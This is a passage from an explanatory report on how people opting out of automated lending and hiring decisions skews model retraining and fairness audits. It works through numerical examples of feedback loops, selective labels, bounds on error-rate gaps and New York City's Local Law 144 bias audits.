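Group B makes up 40% of the lender's applicants but only 3,300 of the 9,000 who stayed, or 36.7%. To see what could happen next, suppose that 10,000 new people with the same 60/40 mix apply in each round, and that the lender retrains only on those who stayed in the latest round. The calculation also needs two made-up rules:

- A group's opt-out rate is 2.5 times the amount by which its error rate exceeds 8%. This gives the original opt-out rates of 5% in A and 17.5% in B.
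- For every percentage point that B's share of the training data falls below 40%, the model's error rate for B rises by 0.6 points. Its error rate for A stays at 10%.

| Round | Model's error rate for all of B | People in B who opt out | People in B who stay | B's share of the next training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 700 | 3,300 | 36.7% |
| 2 | 17% | 900 | 3,100 | 35.2% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 986 | 3,014 | 34.6% |

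The lender's ordinary test might not show any of this. In round 1 it measured a 10% error rate in B because the model would have misjudged 39% of those who left. If that 39% rises to 41% in round 2 and 42% in round 3, the measured rate stays at 10%.

With these numbers, the loop slows and B's share settles at about 34%. If each lost percentage point adds 1.2 points of error instead of 0.6, nobody in B remains by the ninth round. So a lender needs to know how strongly its model's errors depend on the mix of training data and how strongly people respond to those errors. It can measure the first by removing some of B's records and retraining. The second is harder to measure, and nobody has yet done so for a legal right to opt out of a decision model.

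England's health data opt-out shows no such spiral. The opt-out rate was almost the same in January 2024 as in November 2021. But these patients were refusing to let their data be used for research, so a model's mistakes would have given them little reason to opt out.

### Why people leave affects the remedy

A lender that wants to choose a fairness rule to keep its users needs to know whether they leave because the model makes mistakes or because it turns them down. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, showed that under fairly general conditions, once a group's share of the users starts to shrink, it continues to shrink. If people leave because of errors, giving both groups the same error rate keeps their shares in line with the numbers who arrive. Giving them the same approval rate or false positive rate generally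 doesn't, and in simulations these rules left one group badly underrepresented even when more of its members were arriving. If people leave because they are rejected, equal error rates may not help.

Planning ahead may also work better than correcting each version of a model separately. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, simulated people who almost always leave when the model misjudges them, taking their data with them, and have only a small chance of returning. The researchers chose a whole sequence of models to keep as many people as possible in the long run. These models slightly favoured the minority early on, which kept its members in the data, and did better than methods that sought the best model in each round. The researchers also point out that a rule requiring only equal treatment in each round would be satisfied if every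 group disappeared at the same rate.

These simulations assume that people know how well the model treats them. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies candidates who have only published statistics to go on. A firm screens candidates with a model, then gives those who pass a demanding test. Candidates see the model's precision for their group, which is the share of those passing the screen who turn out to be qualified. If the test costs a candidate 0.6 times what the job is worth to them, people in a group with 70% precision apply and those in a group with 55% precision don't. The model's accuracy on the people who apply can then be higher than the firm expected, lower, or the same. A lender that published its error rates by group could likewise change who opts out, although that isn't a good reason to keep them secret.

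People who leave may also get better service elsewhere. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models groups that move between competing providers according to accuracy, while each provider retrains on the people it has. There, a lender could lose most of group B because a competitor had become better at judging its members. Under a right to a human decision, people who opt out are judged by the lender's own loan officers instead of a competitor, so whether leaving harms group B depends on how well those officers judge them.

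### Retraining only on approved applicants

Refusals create a separate feedback loop, because the lender sees repayment only from people it approves. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives a small example of how badly this can go. All applicants would repay, and 90% are type −1 while 10% are type +1. The model gives an applicant of type x a predicted repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where retraining can set θ anywhere from 0 to some maximum. The lender approves anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

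If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0, which gives all applicants a 50% repayment probability and approves them. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it approves only type +1. Those applicants all repay, so a larger θ always fits the data better, and retraining pushes θ to the maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a repayment probability of 0.7%, although they would all repay. The gap between this θ and the best one is as large as the allowed range.

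The example deliberately uses a crude model that can't give both types a high probability. A better model might avoid this mistake, but it still couldn't learn from the approved records how type −1 repays.

The paper's remedy is to train against the worst case for refused applicants. For approved applicants, the model learns from the real outcome. For a refused applicant, the lender sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of repayment. If L₁ is the model's loss when the person repays and L₀ its loss when they don't, the expected loss at a repayment chance p is

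L₀ + p × (L₁ − L₀).

This formula is a straight line in p, so the worst case is always at l or u. Suppose the limits are 10% and 30% and the model predicts a 20% chance of repayment. With the usual logarithmic loss, the expected loss is 0.36 at the lower limit and 0.64 at the upper one, so training has to guard against the 30%. (The method actually minimises a smooth formula, log(e^(l(L₁ − L₀)) + e^(u(L₁ − L₀))) + L₀, because smooth formulas are easier to minimise. It is always higher than the larger of the two losses, by up to 0.69, and comes to about 1.20 here.)

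The limits on a refused applicant's chance of repaying come from similar people whom earlier versions of the model approved. Suppose the chance of repayment can't change by more than 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two applicants' files. If approved applicants one unit away repay 40% of the time, the refused applicant's chance is between 25% and 55%. Each new version may approve somewhat different people, which can narrow the limits further.

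A lending simulation used American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The average gap between the limits for refused applicants narrowed to about eight percentage points. The method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible, and ended closer to the right model than training on approved applicants alone. Reusing data from earlier rounds without the worst-case limits hardly helped. A doubly robust estimator performed very badly, perhaps because a fixed threshold leaves no approved applicants similar to the refused ones to learn from.

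The 15-point limit was known in the main simulation, but a real lender can't learn it from approved applicants alone. When the researchers used values up to 50% too high or too low, the model's overall loss hardly changed. Setting the limit too low can still produce bounds that exclude the truth.

The same method could include people who opted out if the lender may use their files, but it would need wider limits. The method assumes that people with the same file are equally likely to repay whether or not the lender approved them, which is reasonable when the model made every decision from the file. People who opted out may know something the file doesn't show, so the limits for them should come from a follow-up sample.

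### Groups the model never approves

Refusing a group can prevent a model from ever getting the outcome data that would correct it. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) call this censoring in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*. For example, a lender that refuses people without a credit history never learns whether they would have repaid, and the refusal stops them from building a history. The paper cites an estimate that about 26 million American consumers are in this position.

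In one simulation by Chien and colleagues, a group making up 15% of the population had no good outcomes in the original training data. The model never approved any of its members, however often it was retrained. Performance was measured with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random good case above a random bad one. On the data the lender had collected, the model's AUC was 0.81, slightly better than the 0.80 for a model that began with representative data. On the whole population, its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.76 for the model that began with representative data.

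A temporary change can have the same effect. In another simulation, a lender raised its approval threshold for one round, as a bank might in a recession. Every later version of its model refused the group, even after the threshold returned to normal. An increase in opt-outs could do the same if it removed most of a small group's successful borrowers from the training data just before the lender retrained.

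One remedy is to approve some people the model would refuse, as Monedo did with its loans in Spain. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, proved that, in their setting, a lender that learns only from people above its threshold ends up overestimating the typical scores of both good and bad risks. Approving refused applicants at random corrects the estimates in the long run, but it means lending to some people who are very unlikely to repay.

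Yang and colleagues therefore limit both how often the lender explores and how far below the threshold it goes. A lender with a threshold score of 600 might approve 5% of applicants between 540 and 600 and nobody below 540. The method recalculates the lower limit as its estimates improve. Yang and colleagues prove that the method corrects the estimates when scores follow a distribution with a single peak. However, the lender would still get no outcomes from a group whose scores are all below 540.

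Borrowers who default on an experimental loan may also end up with debts and a worse credit record. Chien and colleagues therefore consider recourse, which means telling refused applicants what they could change to get approval. This works best when the change makes people more likely to repay, such as paying off another debt. If it only improves their score, applicants will learn to get approved without becoming more likely to repay. When the lender doesn't know which features affect repayment, Chien and colleagues suggest combining recourse with some random approvals.

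Retraining can benefit when people opt out of the automated decision but not the use of their data. Suppose the model refuses everyone without a credit history, 60 such people ask for a loan officer, and the officers approve 20 of them. The lender can then retrain the model on whether those 20 repaid, which it wouldn't have learned if the model's refusals had stood. However, the 20 are probably better risks than most people without a credit history, because the officers picked them.

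### When selection makes a model more generous

A model trained on such approvals may become too generous to a group that the officers treated harshly. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal. Suppose applicants in groups A and B have identical files, but a loan officer can tell from talking to them that a third of each group has a 90% chance of repaying, a third 70% and a third 50%. The officer requires at least a 60% chance from people in A but, out of prejudice, 80% from people in B. The approved applicants in A then repay 80% of the time on average and those in B 90%, so a model trained on their repayments would rate B as the safer group, even though the two groups are equally likely to repay.

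| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using only approved applicants | 80% | 90% |
| The officer's approval | 67% | 33% |
| Repayment, counting refused applicants as defaulters | 53% | 30% |

The true repayment rate is 70% in both groups. A model trained on approved applicants rates B higher than A, because the officer approved only the best applicants in B. The difference grows with the officer's prejudice. A model that predicts the officer's approval, or that counts everyone the officer refused as a defaulter, copies the prejudice instead. Bias reversal also requires that the officer knows something about applicants that isn't in the file, and that the lender records repayment accurately for both groups.

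Rambachan and Roth checked this with records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model, then removed some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of racial bias. As the simulated bias against African Americans increased, a model trained to predict whether a search found contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two kinds of label placed more of them in that half.

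A favourable prediction can be inaccurate. In the loan example, the model's estimate is 20 points too high for B and 10 points too high for A. Rambachan and Roth also assume unlimited data, whereas the loop that Hashimoto and colleagues describe can start from small random differences. A small group can therefore benefit from favourable predictions on average even though the model is poor at telling the group's good risks from its bad ones.

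Retraining can make a model harsher or more lenient, depending on whether the people who enter the data are worse or better risks than others with the same file. A strict loan officer lets the better risks into the data. With opt-outs, the applicants choose, so the effect can go either way. In the self-employed example, if good risks leave because they expect the model to score them wrongly, the learned default rate rises from 30% to 40% and the next version is harsher on the people who stay. If bad risks leave in the hope of a sympathetic officer, the rate falls to 20% and the next version is more lenient. The small difference in test scores in the Philippine hiring experiment would point towards a harsher model, but it is too little evidence for a lender to assume either direction.

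### Using refusal as information

A model can also learn from a refusal, for example from an income field that someone left blank. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues argue in *I Prefer Not To Say* (2022) that it shouldn't, because it would be inferring something that people chose not to share.

Leemann and colleagues give the example of a health insurer that offers a fitness app. Three customers live in the same state and have the same plan. Two share their fitness scores and have treatment costs of $3,000 and $5,000. The third declines to share a score and has costs of $64,000. A model that uses the fact that a score is missing would predict $64,000 for the next such customer who declines. Under the rule they propose, the model would predict $24,000, the average for all three, while still using the score of anyone who shares it.

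The insurer can produce this result by adding to the training data a copy of each record that has a score, with the score deleted and the costs unchanged. The records with blanks then have the same average costs as everyone with the same state and plan, so a blank adds no information about costs beyond what state and plan already provide.

In tests on eight data sets, ordinary models gave less favourable predictions to people with blanks than a model that ignored the optional field. In a data set on recidivism, the share of favourable predictions for them fell from 51% to 33%. In another, their predicted incomes were 19% lower. With the copied records, these differences almost disappeared. But in six of the eight data sets, including these two, the researchers created the blanks themselves and made them depend on the missing value, so the size of the penalty partly reflects their design.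 The other two had real blanks but concerned a water treatment plant and horses with colic, so neither shows how people behave when they refuse to give information.

The protective rule is less accurate than a model that uses blanks as information. In a test on diabetes data where people shared an optional field only if doing so helped them, the error rate was 26.6% under the protective rule and 23.4% for a model that used the blanks. Without the optional field, it was 29.3%.

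Penalising blanks also pressures people to share. Suppose four customers would cost an insurer $10, $20, $30 and $40, and it charges $25 to anyone who doesn't share their data. The two cheapest customers share to get a lower price. If the insurer then charges the others their average cost, $35, the $30 customer has to share as well to get a lower price. Only the $40 customer still withholds, and their price rises to $40, which is $15 more than they paid at first.

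Under the protective rule, people who withhold their data continue to pay $25. The $30 and $40 customers can keep their data private, but the insurer collects only $80 to cover costs of $100. Leemann and colleagues prove that their rule gives the most accurate predictions possible when people share only if it lowers their price and the firm can't raise the price for those who withhold. The insurer or its customers as a whole still have to cover the missing $20. It still seems right to protect people who exercise a legal right to refuse, because poorer applicants will find that right hard to use if using it raises the price of a loan.

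A lender therefore shouldn't use past opt-outs as a feature in its model. An applicant who refused the model last year and accepts it this year should get the same score as someone with the same file who never refused. The lender still needs opt-out records to test its model, so it should store them separately from the training features.

### Before each retraining

The lender should first compare the new training set with everyone who applied, using its counts of opt-outs by type. A fall from 40% to 36.7% in B's share may not matter much, but the same overall fall could include a drop from 1,000 records to 20 for one type of applicant. If any type has become that rare, the lender can keep older records of similar people who haven't objected, or keep using the current model for those cases until it has more data. It should also fit the new model with and without weights for the missing types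 and check which applicants' decisions change.

Weights can't correct for opt-outs that depend on the outcome, so the lender should test how much these could matter. Suppose it thinks that defaulters could be up to 1.5 times as likely to stay as repayers with the same file, or the reverse. A learned default rate of 30% could then correspond to a true rate from 22% to 39%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if the threshold is 50%, but it could if the threshold is 35%. In that case, the lender should ask some of the people who left for permission to check their cases before it relies on the new model for that type of applicant.

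The lender should compare the old and new versions of the model on people who stayed and on a follow-up sample of people who opted out but agreed to a test. It should also list any types of applicant that several versions in a row have refused completely. A good AUC means little for those types, and the lender would learn more from a few carefully limited approvals than from retraining again.

Finally, the lender should keep the old version ready and first use the new one on a random sample of applicants. If more people in B opt out under the new version, the lender can return to the old one before the next training set loses them too. This works only if applicants can tell how the new version treats people like them, so the lender may have to wait several months to see a difference.

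## Fairness audits when groups opt out at different rates

The lender audits its model by comparing error rates in groups A and B, and finds 10% in each. With 5,700 records from A and 3,300 from B, the measured difference of zero has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. But among everyone eligible, the error rates are 10% in A and 15% in B, so a regulator who applied the audit result to all applicants would miss a gap of five percentage points.

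### Bounds on the gap between two groups

The auditor can calculate worst-case bounds on each group's error rate and then compare them. The lower bound is the error rate if the model would have judged everyone who opted out correctly, and the upper bound is the rate if it would have misjudged them all.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Opted out | 5% | 17.5% |
| Lowest possible error rate | 570 of 6,000, or 9.5% | 330 of 4,000, or 8.25% |
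| Highest possible error rate | 870 of 6,000, or 14.5% | 1,030 of 4,000, or 25.75% |

B's rate minus A's could be as low as 8.25 − 14.5 = −6.25 points, if B's rate is at its lowest and A's at its highest, or as high as 25.75 − 9.5 = +16.25 points, if the reverse is true. So the model could be clearly worse for B, or somewhat worse for A.

The range is 22.5 points wide, the sum of the two opt-out rates. Its width doesn't depend on the measured error rates, so an auditor can tell in advance how much an audit could settle. An auditor can prove that the gap is no more than five points in either direction only if the two opt-out rates add up to 10% or less. To prove that the model is worse for B in this example, the auditor would have to measure an error rate above 17.6% in B, because only then would B's lowest possible rate exceed A's highest.

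Assumptions narrow the range, as they do for a single population. If the model would misjudge between 5% and 40% of the leavers in each group, the gap is between −2.4 and +5.5 points. A stronger assumption, that the model does equally badly on the leavers in both groups, can give the wrong gap. In the example, the model would misjudge 10% of A's leavers and 39% of B's. If an auditor assumed 30% for both, the estimated error rates would be 11% in A and 13.5% in B. That 2.5-point gap appears just because more people in B left, and it is only half of the true gap.

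The lender can calculate these bounds only if it knows which group the people who opted out belonged to. If it knows only that 1,000 people opted out, they could all have come from A or all from B, and the bounds on the gap widen to −13.4 and +20.9 points. Counting opt-outs by group therefore removes about a third of the uncertainty.

### A gap that only the remaining population has

Opt-outs can also create an apparent gap in error rates where none exists. Suppose another model would misjudge 12% of each group, and the same numbers of people leave. The leavers in A are typical of their group, but most of those in B are long-standing customers with simple finances who like dealing with their branch. The model would have judged nearly all of them correctly, so its error rate among the people who remain in B is higher than 12%.

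| Model's errors | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible | 720 of 6,000 (12%) | 480 of 4,000 (12%) |
| Those who left | 36 of 300 (12%) | 18 of 700 (2.6%) |
| Those who stayed | 684 of 5,700 (12%) | 462 of 3,300 (14%) |

In the audit, the model is two points worse for B, a statistically significant difference. If the lender adjusted the model until the measured rates matched, it would probably be less accurate for A than for B at a bank with no opt-out. The lender could have seen this risk from the bounds, which run from about −5 to +18 points and so include zero.

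### Measures that need no outcomes

Error rates require outcomes, which a lender sees only months later and only for the people it approves. An auditor can calculate a selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, as soon as the model has run. Opt-outs distort this rate, although the lender's refusals don't.

Suppose the first model approves 3,900 of the 5,700 people in A who did not opt out and 2,100 of the 3,300 in B who did not. Of those people in B, 2,070 would repay, and the model wrongly rejects 150 of them. The other 1,230 would default, and the model wrongly approves 180 of them. The 700 opt-outs then affect different measures quite differently.

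| Measure for group B | Among those who stayed | Bounds for everyone eligible | Needs outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 63.6% | 52.5% to 70% | No |
| Error rate | 10% | 8.25% to 25.75% | Yes |
| False positive rate | 7.2% | 5.4% to 30.7% | Yes |
| False negative rate | 14.6% | 9.3% to 45.6% | Yes |

The bounds on the false negative rate are twice as far apart as those on the approval rate. This is because only defaulters count towards the false negative rate, and adding 700 defaulters to 1,230 would be a large increase. The last three rows are also calculated as if the lender knew whether the 1,200 people it refused in B would have repaid. In practice it doesn't, so those bounds would be even wider, while the approval rate would be unaffected.

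A follow-up sample also provides selection rates much faster. If 100 randomly chosen leavers from B agree to a test and the model would approve 40 of them, the lender can estimate that same day that B's approval rate for everyone eligible is 59.5%, give or take about 1.7 points. But selection rates can't show whether a difference between groups is a mistake, because one group may really contain more people who would default.

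### Fairness measures on selected data

Goel and colleagues showed that selection rates need the same caution as error rates when whole rows are missing from the data. The share of each group that a model would select depends on the mix of people in the group, and nobody can work out that mix from the remaining rows alone. Their results lead to the following rules for opt-outs.

| What the auditor wants | If recorded features explain who left | If people left for unrecorded reasons linked to the outcome |
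|---|---|---|
| Default rates for people with given features | The remaining records are enough | Not recoverable |
| Selection rates by group | Recoverable with the leavers' features | Recoverable with the leavers' features |
| Error rates by group | Recoverable with the leavers' features | Not recoverable, even with their features |

The first row needs a qualification. If group membership itself affects repayment, perhaps because employers discriminate against borrowers in B, the auditor has to estimate default rates separately for each group. Pooling the groups gives a wrong answer even when the lender recorded everything that explains who left.

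Goel and colleagues tested the effect of missing rows by deleting the training records of people with a low predicted chance of a favourable outcome and leaving the test data complete. On the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, they used a method that adjusts a model to equalise the groups' selection rates. The rates then differed by about 2 points on the incomplete training data and by about 27 points, in the opposite direction, on the complete test data. On a data set about incomes, they used a method that gives some training records extra weight. The disadvantaged group's selection rate was 78% of the other group's when the model learned from complete data, but 56% when it learned from incomplete data. Because the researchers chose which records to delete, these results illustrate a possible effect and don't estimate how opt-outs usually affect fairness.

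In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018), Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou found a similar problem in police records. They trained a model on people whom New York officers had stopped, and adjusted it with a standard method meant to give each racial group equal opportunity. They then weighted the records to represent the whole city. Goel and colleagues report that the adjusted model would target up to 20% of innocent white Hispanic people and 14% to 15% of innocent Black people, compared with 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people. Kallus and Zhou could weight the records because they had data on the general population. A lender would need similar data on everyone who applied.

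This is only an analogy for opt-outs, because police officers chose whom to stop. The direction of the error can vary. Rambachan and Roth also used New York police records, and found that selection by biased officers can make a model more favourable to the group those officers treat harshly.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull showed how to measure racial gaps in bail decisions despite missing outcomes. A raw difference in release rates could reflect different risks of misconduct, but nobody observes whether detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. Their method relies on New York courts assigning judges more or less at random. Suppose that among white defendants, 18% of those released by judges who release 70% misbehave, and 20% of those released by judges who release 80%. Extending that trend to a judge who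 releases everybody gives an average risk of 24% for all white defendants. Suppose the same method gives 30% for Black defendants.

The average risk is enough to compare like with like. Take 1,000 defendants from each group.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 700 |
| Released and misbehaved | 160 | 154 |
| Would misbehave, out of 1,000 | 240 | 300 |
| Release rate of those who would misbehave | 160 of 240, or 67% | 154 of 300, or 51% |
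| Release rate of those who would not | 640 of 760, or 84% | 546 of 700, or 78% |

In this example, judges release Black defendants less often than white defendants, both among those who would misbehave and among those who would not. If both groups had the same mix of risks, the gap in release rates would be about 9 percentage points instead of 10. In the real data, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull concluded that about two-thirds of the gap remained after this kind of adjustment.

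The lender can use the same reasoning if it randomises reminders about the opt-out. Suppose a reminder raises B's opt-out rate from 17.5% to 25% and lowers its measured error rate from 10% to 7.7%. Extending a straight line through these two points back to an opt-out rate of zero gives an error rate of about 15.4%. If A's measured error rate stays at 10% with or without the reminder, the estimated gap is 5.4 points, close to the true five. The estimate depends on the trend staying linear below 17.5%, where the lender has no data. In a small group, the two measured rates would also be too noisy to draw a useful line.

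Where no such experiment exists, an auditor can ask how much selection would change the conclusion. Jake Fawkes and colleagues did this for 14 standard data sets and three kinds of model in *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), and found that even minor flaws in the data could change fairness results greatly. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* cites their observation that most data sets used to test fairness methods already have some selection bias. Suppose the lender's regulator accepts a gap of up to three percentage points and A's true error rate is 10%. B's rate can be at most 13%, so the model fails if it would misjudge more than (13% − 8.25%) ÷ 17.5% = 27% of the people who left B. The lender can compare that figure with whatever it knows about those people.

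### New York City's hiring audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires audits that cover only selection. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must examine each tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

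The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection gives an example. A tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

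The city sets no minimum ratio. Auditors often compare the result with the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 does not bar an employer from using a tool whose ratio falls below 0.8, but DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) states that employers must still obey anti-discrimination laws.

The audit must normally use "historical data", meaning data the employer collected while using the tool to assess people. People the employer assessed another way will therefore usually be missing from both parts of the ratio, along with people who saw that the employer used AI and never applied. Employers can also pool their data, which makes it harder to see the effect of opt-outs at any one of them. The published summary must give the number of applicants in each group, but not the number who asked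 for a different process.

Employers must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Under the law, the notice must allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the department's rule explicitly does not require an employer to provide an alternative process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", which overstates it, because the employer can refuse the request unless another law entitles the candidate to an accommodation. The notice can be a general statement on the employer's careers page, which many applicants may never read. Requests are therefore likely to be rarer than under a true opt-out, and an employer's willingness to grant them will affect who remains in the data.

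### How leaving changes an impact ratio

Suppose a tool would select 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 350 of 1,000 in group B. The impact ratio for B is 35% ÷ 50% = 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. The employer grants an alternative process to some applicants in B, and nobody in A asks for one.

| Who leaves group B | Selected among those who stay | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
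| Nobody | 350 of 1,000 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 125 people the tool would reject | 350 of 875 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 200 people the tool would reject | 350 of 800 | 43.8% | 0.88 |
| 200 people half as likely to be selected as the group average | 315 of 800 | 39.4% | 0.79 |
| 200 typical people | 280 of 800 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 100 people the tool would select | 250 of 900 | 27.8% | 0.56 |

When everyone who leaves is a likely reject, the measured ratio is the true ratio divided by the share of the group that stays. Here the tool moves from failing to passing if just 12.5% of group B leaves, although it treats every applicant as before. An employer could exploit this by steering weak candidates from B towards the alternative process. In the Philippine hiring experiment, by contrast, applicants who asked for a human did slightly better on later tests. If that pattern were stronger in one group, that group's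 measured ratio would fall.

With scoring tools, opt-outs in one group also affect the other group's figures, because they change the median. Suppose 100 people in each group take a test, and 60 in A and 40 in B score above the median, so the ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.67. If 20 low scorers in B opt out, the median rises, and only 90 of the remaining 180 people score above it. If six people in A and four in B fall below the new median, A's rate drops from 60% to 54% even though nobody in A opted out, B's rate rises from 40% to 45%, and the ratio rises to 0.83.

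When a group is small, one opt-out can change every other group's ratio or allow the auditor to leave the group out of the comparison. Another of the department's examples has 168 people, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. Three of the four score above the median, giving the group a rate of 75%, tied for the highest. If the fourth man opts out, the rate rises to 100% and every other group's ratio falls by about a quarter. The auditor could avoid this by leaving the group out, because the rule allows that for groups below 2% of the data and the opt-out reduces this group's share from 2.4% to 1.8%.

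For this reason, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against comparing a single ratio with a fixed threshold. The thesis instead proposes a test that adapts to group size and shows the smallest gap an audit could detect. If opt-outs shrink a group from 80 people to 40, that gap grows by roughly 40%, even if those who left were typical. But the test accounts only for chance, so an auditor would still need bounds for the people who left.

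### What employers have published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits under Local Law 144, because the city keeps no public collection. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers must repeat the audit every year they use a tool, but for the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024.

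Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a separate search of 267 employers, which found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation. The low numbers therefore don't prove that most employers broke the law.

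Employers with bad results may also be less likely to publish them. The researchers cited by Consumer Reports suggest that lawyers may consider it safer to break the audit law than to publish evidence that could help someone sue for discrimination. If so, the published audits are not a representative sample. Even among these, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from comparisons involving race rather than sex alone.

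The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

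Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that its commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but those audits would still leave out anyone the tool didn't assess.

### Applicants who withhold their race or sex

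People who accept the model's decision but decline to give their race or sex are missing only from the comparison of groups. This gap is often larger than the one opt-outs are likely to cause. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex for some applicants, and in several, the applicants missing this information far outnumbered the rest. DCWP doesn't allow audits to fill the gap with inferred race or sex. An employer with too little data can use test data instead. This formally solves the problem, but the researchers found one audit that had used randomly generated scores for made-up applicants.

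The department's example of a selection tool shows how much the missing answers could matter. The tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose none of them gave their race. Gerchick and colleagues' method places all 250 in one group, first as rejected applicants and then as successful ones, while keeping the other groups' rates the same.

| Group | Measured ratio | If all 250 belonged to the group and the tool rejected them | If all 250 belonged to the group and the tool selected them |
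|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants (170 of 390 selected) | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| Native American applicants (18 of 41 selected) | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.78 |

Here the ratio always uses white applicants as the comparison group, so it can exceed 1. The researchers applied this method to the published audits that gave enough information and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

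The employer could narrow these ranges because it knows how many of the 250 the tool selected. If it selected 100, at most 100 selected and 150 rejected applicants from this group could be Black, and the ratio for Black applicants would lie between 0.61 and 1.07 if white applicants' rate stays the same. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the number of people in the unknown category but not their selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing both.

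The published counts don't show who these people are, but research on résumés provides indirect evidence. In *Whitened Résumés* (2016), Sonia Kang and colleagues interviewed Black and Asian students, some of whom said they hid or played down signs of their race on job applications because they expected discrimination. In a related experiment, applicants did this less when the employer said it valued diversity. A résumé isn't a demographic form, but these findings suggest that people may withhold their race because of how they expect an employer to treat them. The answers may therefore be most incomplete where applicants most fear discrimination, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the missing people are a random sample.

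Opt-outs make missing race data a bigger problem if the people who opt out also withhold their race. Someone who does both is missing from the error rates and from the count of opt-outs by group. The lender should therefore ask all applicants, including those who opt out, for their race and sex. It should ask separately from the application, explain that it will use the answers only for audits, and let people decline to answer.

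### What an audit report should state

The report should begin with the population it describes. The lender's summary could look like this.

| Item | Entry for the lender's model |
|---|---|
| People the audit measured | The 9,000 applicants the model scored |
| People the conclusion is about | All 10,000 eligible applicants |
| Opted out of the model's decision | 5% of A and 17.5% of B |
| Measured error rates | 10% in A and 10% in B |
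| B's error rate minus A's, for everyone eligible | Between −6.25 and +16.25 points |
| Measured approval rates | 68.4% in A and 63.6% in B |
| B's approval rate divided by A's | 0.93 as measured, and between 0.75 and 1.08 for everyone eligible |
| Narrower estimates | The result of any follow-up sample, with the number who declined to take part |
| Race or sex unknown | The number of people, and the model's approval rate for them |
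| The human route | Applications, approvals and later defaults in each group |

If the lender doesn't know the groups of some people who opted out, it should report how many there are and widen the bounds to account for them. It should count people who refused data use on a separate line, because the model still decides their cases. If a group is very small, the lender may have to combine categories so that readers can't identify anyone, and it should say that it has done so. It should state each assumption next to the figures that depend on it.

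UK public bodies could record opt-out rates by adapting the health service's existing equality assessment. Mourby describes it as having a row for each protected group, with the likely effects of a proposal and the steps that would reduce harm, and opt-out rates could be added to each row. UK public bodies must also look into possible discrimination, a duty that goes further than Local Law 144, under which an auditor only has to count the people whose race or sex is unknown.

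The last row of the lender's table matters because an employer or lender can improve its model's figures by moving people to a worse process. In the hiring example, the tool's published impact ratio rose to 0.88 after 200 applicants in B who were likely to be rejected opted out. If human recruiters then select 20 of those 200, the employer has selected 370 of the 1,000 applicants in B overall, and the ratio for the whole process is 0.74.
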